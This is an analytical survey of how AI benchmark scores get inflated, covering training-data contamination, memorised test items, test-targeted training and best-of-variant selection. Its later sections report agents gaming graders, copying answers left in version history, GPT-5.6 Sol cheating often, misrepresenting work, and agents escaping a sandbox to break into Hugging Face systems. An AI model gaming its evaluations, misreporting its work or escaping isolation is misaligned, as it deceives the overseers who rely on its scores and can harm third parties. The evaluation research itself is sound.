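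Checking that a test's source documents predate a discovery does not rule out temporal contamination. For example, a test might give a model the evidence available in some past year and ask it to predict which gene causes a disease. Even if the question is new and the sources all predate the discovery, a model whose training data extends past the discovery can recall the answer instead of predicting it. Test designers can avoid this problem by using questions that nobody could answer when the training data ended.

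The remaining types are distributional contamination, in which new questions follow a pattern that is very common in the training data, and acquired contamination, in which the system finds the answers during the test.

Angulo and colleagues conclude that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. This is right about training, because keeping questions secret doesn't limit what a model has learned about their subject. The conclusion is slightly too strong for acquired contamination. A private test set keeps the answer key offline, so a system with web access can't look it up, though it may still find the answers elsewhere.

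Whether prior knowledge counts as contamination also depends on what people use the score to claim. A doctor who has read the case reports isn't cheating on a test of medical knowledge, but having read them would spoil a test of whether the doctor can work out an unknown cause from evidence.

The taxonomy has had little testing. Two outside coders applied it to system cards (the reports that companies publish with their models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of 38 documents, 5% fully described a control for direct contamination and another 16% mentioned one, while none dealt with all five types. These rates are rough because the coders often disagreed, mainly about whether a category applied. The audit tested only whether people could classify what a document disclosed, so it doesn't show whether the five types cover every real case.

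### Methods of detection

The simplest way to detect direct contamination is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. This requires access to the data, and it misses test questions that have been reworded. It also can't detect temporal contamination, because a new question about a known discovery may share no text with the training data.

Outsiders can usually examine only the model, not its training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in how it behaves. One sign is unusually low loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that gives every next word a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 90% has a loss of 0.11. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that low loss doesn't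 have to mean memorisation. School mathematics problems are formulaic, so a good model may predict them well without having seen them.

Another method is to give a model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. But the first half can reveal a lot about the rest. Anyone who reads the first half of the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips can guess that the question will ask for the total.

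Researchers can also write new problems in the style of an existing benchmark. In 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, calling the new set GSM1k. A model that relies on remembered answers should score lower on the new problems. However, a lower score could also mean that the new problems are harder, or that the model had learned the old benchmark's style without seeing its questions. And a model that remembers the answers but can also do the mathematics may score equally well on both.

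None of these methods can establish for certain whether a closed model was trained on test material, because its developer keeps the training data and the model's inner workings secret. Outsiders may catch such a model reciting a test question, which is good evidence that it was trained on the question. Failing to catch it shows very little, because training on a question can improve a model's score even if the model doesn't repeat the question. Angulo and colleagues therefore want people who publish scores to be able to enter "unknown" for each type of contamination, with a reason: nobody could check, nobody did check, or the answer is confidential. This seems better than a blank, since it at least shows readers where they depend on the developer's word.

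### Four base models and twenty benchmarks

Qin and colleagues avoided the weakness of half-given questions by giving the model no part of the question they hoped to find. They tested four base models, one each from Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

For each of 20 benchmarks, Qin and colleagues showed the model a few solved examples and then a test question. They turned off the setting that normally stops a model once it has answered, and let it write until it reached a length limit. A base model then tends to continue the list with more questions and answers. The researchers compared these with the test items they had not shown the model.

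Their matching rule required the model to produce, in one item, the complete question, all its answer options or any accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but a paraphrase didn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution; a different working program didn't count. For GSM8K, it had to produce the question and the final number, but not the working.

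Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base model reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level ones. Programming skill can't explain why, after answering one HumanEval problem, the model wrote out the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble".

WinoGrande's puzzles come in near-identical pairs, so a model shown one puzzle in its prompt can reproduce the other without having memorized it. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark, but Qin and colleagues say these matches aren't evidence of a leak. They also warn that a reproduction rate of zero doesn't show that a model's training data was clean.

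The results don't show how the tests got into ERNIE's training data. IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, a Chinese news report on the model's release in November 2026, relays Baidu's statement that the data included web pages in many languages and code from public repositories, both filtered for quality. Benchmark files can turn up in either place, so the tests may have been included by accident. ERNIE recited questions in test-set order, which suggests that the training data contained whole files and not just scattered quotations.

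### Marking every reproduced question wrong

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's scores, giving no credit for any question that the model had reproduced. ERNIE fell from first place to last:

| Base model | GSM8K reproduced | HumanEval reproduced | Average score | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 80.1% | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 4.4% | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
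| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 5.1% | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.8% | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The recalculated score almost certainly underestimates a model's ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it also remembers. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.21% to 17.21%. Yet ERNIE scored 74.60% on the competition problems in MATH-500, the best of the four models, and none of them reproduced a single MATH-500 problem together with its answer. A model that can solve that many competition problems should be able to solve far more than 17% of GSM8K's school problems.

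Recalculated scores on HumanEval depend heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions, with more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions, but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solution. Its recalculated score is therefore 3.66% on HumanEval and 78.66% on HumanEval+. Neither score is a reliable measure of how well ERNIE programs. The lower one is correct only if ERNIE couldn't have solved any of the questions it remembered, and the higher one includes questions whose solutions it may have memorised from HumanEval.

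Another option is to exclude the reproduced questions instead of marking them wrong. Qin and colleagues don't report scores calculated this way, but their figures are enough to work them out. On GSM8K, ERNIE solved about 92% of the questions it reproduced and 86% of the others. On GPQA-Main, it solved 76% of the questions it reproduced and 50% of the others, close to the 48% to 51% that the other three models scored on the whole test. Recall may therefore have helped ERNIE a lot with difficult science and only a little with school mathematics, although the questions it reproduced could also have been easier.

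This calculation puts ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks at about 84%, which would keep it in first place. It surely corrects too little, since a model that reproduces four-fifths of a test was probably trained on the rest too. ERNIE's true rank could be anywhere between these two results. The study is strong evidence that ERNIE was trained on the tests, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

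A smaller fault in the recalculated averages is that they deduct the WinoGrande matches, which Qin and colleagues don't regard as leaks. Those deductions account for about a third of the points that the DeepSeek and Tencent models lost, so both models appear even less contaminated without them.

### Hidden test rules and Kimi K3.1

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out a task on a computer by running commands and editing files. The agent gets written instructions, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. An agent trained on those tests might have learned requirements that aren't in its instructions.

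Schaeffer and Räuker, of R40 Research, reported signs of this in a November 2026 paper that has not been peer reviewed, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*. They studied Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to a summary by Qin and colleagues, the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When a task was edited to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 still followed the old rule.

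Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. They found at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) for K3.1 Pro and on 1 of 63 for K3. The 14.3% is a share of tasks and the original 23.3% is a share of attempts, so they are not estimates of the same quantity. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would begin by listing its instructions. K3.1 Pro then listed hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

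One task called for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, but its instructions gave no limits for the voices. K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden test would check for all four. Vocal ranges are fairly conventional, so musical knowledge might explain some of this. An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, and it could also have mistaken good guesses for memories. K3's low rate is some evidence against these explanations, but K3.1 Pro is a stronger model and may simply guess better. The edited task is stronger evidence of memorization, because a model that was only guessing at a missing instruction should drop its guess once the instructions contradict it.

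Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot's own tests, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Qin and colleagues describe one task on which K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to a calculation, rejected it because of a prohibition that wasn't in its instructions, and submitted a number that the hidden test accepted. They don't estimate how much of the 65.7% score depends on remembered rules.

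### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before a human fixed it, and its solution must pass tests that the model can't see during the run. But each project's developers published those tests together with the human fix, and many companies train their models on such code.

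OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 problems for unfair tests and other faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so this rate can't be applied to the other 362. Still, the faulty problems in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

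In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the description left out.

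*Relic* (2026) distinguishes between hiding test cases and hiding requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, it is fair to test the program on a JSON file that nobody has seen before. If the task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV, it is unfair to also test a third format.

An unfair test can still reveal prior exposure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in fifty solvers who had never seen the human fix would choose the required name, `get_annotation`, while half of those who had seen it would remember the name. A pass would then multiply the odds of prior exposure by 25. On a fair test, a skilled solver would pass with or without having seen the fix, so a pass is much weaker evidence of exposure.

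OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of these, involving the software Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes, which aren't part of the benchmark, so keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented the leak. Angulo and colleagues make the same argument about derivative contamination.

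Such a pass does not prove exposure, because a model might infer the expected name from the surrounding code, or the reviewers might have been wrong to think the problem almost impossible. But those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on a benchmark of 500, which is more than the best published score had gained in the previous six months, when it rose 6 points from 74.9% to 80.9%.

To get more direct evidence, OpenAI also gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the human fix, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. A separate judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced a fix or the exact wording of a description for at least some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the fix, including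 the line numbers.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its problems during training and no longer show meaningful improvement in real software work. The audit makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, since OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model remembered or how much the model's score depended on them.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. By OpenAI's AI-assisted count, about 170 were broken in other ways, mostly because they required something the model had no fair way to know. If those tasks were impossible to pass without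 inside information, a model without it could score at most about 77%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. Some of the tasks may have been solvable, or the model may have seen some of the answers.

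## Training and selecting for the test without seeing its answers

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without the test's answers getting into the training data. One way is test-targeted training, which means training the model on material made to resemble a benchmark but not on the test items themselves. The small model in *TinyGSM* got its score on GSM8K this way. Another is to test many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

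Qin and colleagues call test-targeted training "benchmaxxing". Besides writing imitation questions, a developer can tune a model to a benchmark's answer format or guess what its grader rewards. Qin and colleagues treat benchmaxxing as separate from leaks of test items, while Angulo and colleagues count training on a test's pattern as a type of contamination. Searching the training data for test questions can't detect this kind of training, because the questions aren't there.

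### When practice invalidates a score

People also learn by practising on similar problems. A student who prepares for a mathematics exam with past papers isn't cheating, and if they do well, we normally conclude that they learned some mathematics. Language models get all their abilities from training, so if practice alone made a score invalid, no model's score would be valid.

Practice invalidates a score when it raises the score more than it raises the ability the score is supposed to measure. We can check for this by changing the task in ways that shouldn't matter to someone with the ability.

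In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. Suppose a model has practised on thousands of similar problems. If we change the numbers to 60 and a third as many, the answer becomes 80, and a model that has only memorised "72" will fail. If we keep the original numbers but mention that five of the clips were blue, the answer is still 72, but a model that has learned to use every number in the question may subtract the five and answer 67. If we say that Natalia sold 72 clips in total, half as many in May as in April, and ask how many she sold in April, the model has to work backwards to 48. A model that has only practised adding half of the number it is given will answer 108.

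The number of these changes a model should handle depends on what is claimed about its abilities. A model that handles only new numbers can still do one kind of two-step sum. Cobbe and colleagues wanted GSM8K to probe informal reasoning, and a model capable of that should also be able to ignore the blue clips and work backwards. To support a claim of general intelligence, the ability would have to transfer to tasks that look nothing like school mathematics.

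Transfer is a good criterion, but developers can train for it too. If they know that the test will contain irrelevant details, they can generate a million practice problems that contain them. In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, Hackett explains Chollet's distinction between two kinds of generalisation. A system generalises in the ordinary sense if it can handle cases that weren't in its training data. Developer-aware generalisation also requires it to handle cases that its developer didn't encounter while designing it. Hackett adds that any case developers guessed and prepared for should count as one they encountered. Developers who use a language model to think up practice problems also benefit from what it has learned about how people design tests.

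The changes to Natalia's problem are therefore informative only if the developer didn't prepare the model for them. Even then, they test what the model can do, not how efficiently it learned. Testing abilities is enough under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which concerns only abilities, but not under Chollet's.

### Dense sampling of a task space

The ARC-AGI puzzles were supposed to be hard to practise for, because every puzzle is different and the official test puzzles are private. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run competitions on these tests, describes how a developer can get around both protections:

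1. Ask a model to generate more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have a model solve them and write out its reasoning.
3. Check the solutions automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning.
5. Repeat.

The Foundation thinks this can produce millions of puzzles, enough that almost any test puzzle will resemble one the model has practised. The model then has little or no need to adapt to anything new during the test, even though the test was designed to measure that ability.

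Dense sampling is much more practical than Roitblat's scheme of generating every possible grid and paying people to label it, because it only has to cover the kinds of rules that puzzle designers use. A model trained to reflect shapes on thousands of grids can reflect a shape on a grid it has never seen.

Dense sampling needs private test puzzles that resemble the public ones and solutions that a computer can check reliably. The second requirement is awkward for benchmark designers, because the automatic, exact scoring they want for cheap and indisputable results also lets developers check millions of practice solutions. The Foundation says that current reasoning models can automate a domain when they have enough knowledge of it and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

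Some competitors have openly trained on artificial puzzles. The Nvidia team that won the ARC Prize in 2025 trained a fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters, on such puzzles and then trained it further during the test. According to Hackett, the team modified a system built by another team, the ARChitects, and improved it mainly with more and better artificial data. The ARChitects had also cut down their model's vocabulary until it could do little except represent ARC puzzles. That is reasonable engineering for a competition, but it would be strange to call the result a step towards a system that can learn anything.

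The companies behind the largest models disclose much less about their training. The Foundation believes that these models' training also involved dense sampling of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received each puzzle as a grid of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stood for which colour. Yet in its reasoning the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does.

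The model had almost certainly learned about ARC-AGI during training. Even if it had worked out that the numbers stood for ten known colours, it would guess two of them correctly only one time in 90.

The model's use of the colour code doesn't show that Google had trained it on a dense sample of puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and its public puzzles are meant for training. A model could learn the code from those puzzles or from people's discussions of them, whether or not its developer had generated new ones. We would expect to see the code in either case, so it is only weak evidence of dense training. We also can't tell from one passage of reasoning how much the model's familiarity with the puzzles raised its score, or whether anyone at Google intended it.

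The Foundation may still be right, since it has seen far more of these models' answers than it quotes. But it also says that progress on ARC-AGI-2 confirms that modern models "excel at reasoning", which is hard to reconcile with its belief that dense sampling compromised the same test. Perhaps the scores reflect both reasoning and dense sampling, but we don't know how much of each. Puzzles that people find as hard as the current ones, but whose rules are unlike any in the public set, would help separate the two. The Foundation now recommends that designers make their private tests differ from their public examples in this way.

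### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart described how the statistical connection between a measure and something that can't be measured directly, such as the health of an economy, may break down when people try to influence the measure. Hackett gives the usual version of what became known as Goodhart's law, that a useful measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. For instance, if a government rewards hospitals for shorter stays, they may send patients home before they are well.

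ARC-AGI scores were informative in 2019 because nobody knew a good way to score highly without adapting to new problems. A competition with a large prize gave people a reason to look for one. The same thing had happened with chess, which seemed to require general intelligence until programmers set out to win at it.

Hackett thinks the problem has no solution. Developers can't work towards a benchmark unless they know something about it, but anything they know helps them guess its contents, and a test they can guess "will permit unintelligent solutions". For a test to be fully robust, developers could be told only how to exchange data with it, that an average person could pass it, and that such a person would get enough examples to learn from. Hackett considers this absurd, partly because no developer could reasonably build a system for completely unknown tasks.

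That seems too pessimistic. People already give language models tasks their developers never anticipated, and some of the results are good. A secret test of this kind would be a poor guide for engineers, but it could still measure systems they had built for other reasons, much as Goertzel suggested with his varied, unannounced tasks. And if a developer can predict only half of a test's puzzle types, the score is weaker evidence but still worth something. The usual wording of Goodhart's law obscures this because it implies that a measure is either useful or useless.

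### Experiments with altered tasks

Researchers can look for the effects of test-targeted training by altering a benchmark's tasks and seeing whether scores fall. Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced a well-known early example, GSM-Symbolic, in 2024. According to Angulo and colleagues, models that scored highly on mathematical word problems often failed when someone changed the people's names, changed the numbers or added an irrelevant clause. This finding is about 2024 models, and today's may do much better.

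Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring any model, so that a researcher can't try many and report only the most damaging. They also recommend using only alterations that leave the tested ability the same, and publishing the scores on the original and altered tests with their margins of error. They call a difference too large to be chance "evidence, not proof" that the model relied on familiar patterns.

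A recent experiment of this kind uses DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says it has 113 long programming tasks in 91 open-source projects. The designers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects, so a model can't have learned a solution from a project's public history, as it could with SWE-bench Verified. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the tests to match. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames.

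Qin and colleagues ran two agents on both versions with the same harness. They gave the agents four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one:

| Version of the tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Fall in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the falls. A cautious calculation, which counts each task once however many times the agent tried it, puts them at about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors. Statisticians usually consider a difference of more than two standard errors unlikely to be due to chance. The true figures are probably higher, because comparing two versions of the same task removes some of the noise.

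Qin and colleagues say the results suggest that models may be overfitting, or learning the details of particular benchmarks at the expense of skills that carry over to other tasks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, because a new requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. If each alteration added a step that any competent agent gets right about 82% of the time, DeepSeek's score would fall from 75.8% to about 62% even if it had never seen anything like DeepSWE. The two agents also lost similar shares of their successes, 18% and 19%. We would expect this if the alterations made the tasks harder for everyone, although it could also mean that both companies had trained for the benchmark to a similar extent.

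A good control would be to give both versions to programmers who had seen neither, or to a capable model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared. If they also lost nearly a fifth of their successes, difficulty alone could explain the drops. If they did equally well on both versions, familiarity would be a much better explanation.

Designers of a new benchmark could build in a stronger control by writing two versions of every task at the same time, tossing a coin to decide which one to publish, and keeping the other private. Because of the coin toss, neither set should be harder on average. If later models did better on the published set by more than chance would explain, the difference would have to come from exposure to that set. The difference still wouldn't show whether a model had practised on the published tasks themselves or on imitations of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result on MaxxBench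 is uncertain in the same way, since there is evidence that the model memorised hidden rules from another benchmark.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, compares six models on a new benchmark and its predecessor, FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition deliberately made the new tasks harder. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter. All six models scored 9 to 26 points lower on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and went from third place to last.

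Some models' scores may have fallen further because their developers had trained harder for the old version, or because those models cope worse with large changes to a program. We can't tell which from these scores.

### Choosing the best of several variants

A company can inflate its score without training for the test. Suppose it makes ten equally good variants of a model, tests each one, and publishes the highest score. Each score is partly luck, because a variant may happen to get questions that suit it, so the published score is that of the luckiest variant.

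If the luck follows a bell curve and is independent for each variant, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above its true ability. The best of two gains about 0.6 and the best of fifty about 2.2, so the first few variants add the most.

This matters more on small tests. If a model can solve 90% of problems of some kind, chance gives its score a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points on a test of 1,000 problems and 3 points on a test of 100. Reporting the best of ten would add about 1.5 points on the larger test and 4.6 on the smaller one. Many announced records beat the previous best by no more than that.

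In practice the variants won't be equally good, and trying several is a normal way to improve a model. The winner is probably better than the average variant, but by less than the gap in their scores. If the real differences between variants are about as large as the differences due to luck, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average will be real. The company can correct for this by testing the winner again on new questions and publishing only the second result.

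Selection of this kind has affected Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences. A user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses between them. The Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their contests. If two models have ratings *a* and *b*, the probability that users prefer the first is

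1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>*b* − *a*</sup>)

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and the method looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that some companies had privately tested many variants on the Arena and published only the best. The Arena let companies withdraw results they didn't like. Its rating method can't correct for this because it uses the published variant's votes as if that variant hadn't been chosen for its high score. In the paper's simulations of 0 to 50 private variants, the best variant's average score rose with the number tested.

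Part of that rise may be real, since a company that tries fifty variants is more likely to find a better one. The inflation would also shrink if the published model collected enough new votes to outweigh the early, lucky ones. The stronger complaint is that testing many variants is unfair to a company that submits one model and accepts the result, because it will look worse than an equally good rival that submitted twenty.

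Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena showed proprietary models to users more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. Over time, this gave the companies behind proprietary models much more data from the Arena. A company that trains on this data is practising for the test, even if no user ever repeats a prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the result is overfitting to the Arena at the expense of general quality.

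*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions. That may be true, but the private testing is no evidence for it, because choosing the luckiest of many variants would inflate scores even if every vote were a perfect judgement of quality. The unequal access to data is more relevant, because a company that trains on users' votes learns what those users like, and they may like a confident answer that is wrong.

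## Finding answers or exploiting the scoring during the test

A language model that takes GSM8K reads a question and writes an answer. It cannot open the file of correct answers, so an inflated score comes from its training or from its developer's choice of which results to publish. An agent, however, can run code, read files and search the web, and it can use these tools to do the task or to get a high score without doing it.

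### Acquired answers and grader gaming

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives a harmless example of a weak scorer. If a task is to find the shortest walking route, but the scorer checks only that the route goes through the right points, an agent could get credit for a driving route. This is grader gaming, because the scorer records a success that the agent didn't achieve. If the agent had instead found the correct walking route in a file left on the test computer, it would have acquired the answer.

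Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether an act gives the system information about the answer or changes how the scorer treats an answer that is already fixed. The two require different remedies. A stricter scorer would reject the driving route but accept the copied walking route, which is correct. Deleting the leftover file would prevent the copying but would not affect the driving route.

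Evaluators can accidentally leave answers in the test environment. A software project's version history, for instance, may contain the fix that the agent is supposed to write. Answers may also be on the web, even for a brand-new benchmark, since an agent can find them the day they are published. Evaluators can cut off the network, but isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the agents had obtained test solutions there, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. It remains disputed whether the agents reached an answer key.

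### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

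odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *k* determines how quickly the odds fall. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves 30 as intended, cheats on 40 and fails 30. Its success rate is 30% if we count cheating as failure, 70% if we count it as success, and 50% (30 out of 60) if we exclude the cheated attempts. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third, these rates imply horizons of about 5, 85 and 20 hours respectively. The estimates differ so much because the odds of success fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate change in the success rate corresponds to a very large change in task length.

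METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. By this standard Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. One set of runs gave three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
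|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The estimate that leaves out the cheating attempts has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so its interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The lowest estimate still depends on METR having caught the cheating, and on the assumption that the model would have failed those attempts without cheating.

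Even Sol's rank depends on which rule is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while 270 hours would be more than twenty times as long. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

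Time horizons have other weaknesses, though for Sol they look small by comparison. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the choice of rule moved Sol's by a factor of about 24. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the shape of the curve. In its data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so progressing from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

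Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which its own researchers score. Longer tasks should extend the range METR can measure, but METR still has to decide how to treat attempts in which a model cheats.

### Which rule suits a claim about ability

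METR's usual method is the right one for showing that Sol can do software tasks of a certain length, because only honest successes support that claim. It gives a cautious estimate as long as METR catches most of the cheating. But it is poor evidence that Sol *can't* do longer tasks, since a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Marking ERNIE's memorised questions wrong had the same drawback. The drawback matters for safety, where people often want to know that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

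Leaving out the cheated attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on its other attempts at similar tasks. This inflates the model's score if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

Cheats shouldn't count as successes, even though finding a hidden answer often takes skill, because it isn't the skill the test is supposed to measure. An agent that finds the answer to a programming task has shown that it can search a computer, which wouldn't help someone who wanted a working program for a new problem.

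It is better to close the loophole and run the task again than to apply any of these rules. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* with a task that required agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by fetching the published description. After the researchers cut off outside network access and gave each model three new attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed once and the other two models never did. So at least one of the three could do the work, though not reliably. Three attempts are too few to say much about the other two.

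### Audits of agent benchmarks

Some auditors look for tasks that an agent *could* pass without solving. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. The models found them in 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0. A later paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), reports shortcuts in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both papers count 3,632 successful shortcuts, so the later result seems to be a recount of the same runs and not independent confirmation.

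*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found a much higher rate. In nine of the ten agent benchmarks it examined, an agent could pass almost every task without solving it. The paper attributes this to major flaws in the design of whole benchmarks rather than mistakes in individual tasks. That would explain the high rate, since one flaw in shared scoring software can affect every task that uses it.

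These audits show what happens when someone sets out to beat a benchmark, but measuring how often models cheat unprompted requires examining ordinary runs. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test records from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and at least 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, models obtained answers in at least 0.1% of runs and gamed the grader in at least 0.2%.

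Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, found much higher rates among newer models. They used language models to judge 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A run counted as a violation only if the record contained evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the benchmark or misrepresented its work, in a way that affected or was meant to affect its grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended and later disowned, most violations involved solutions left in a project's version history:

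| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
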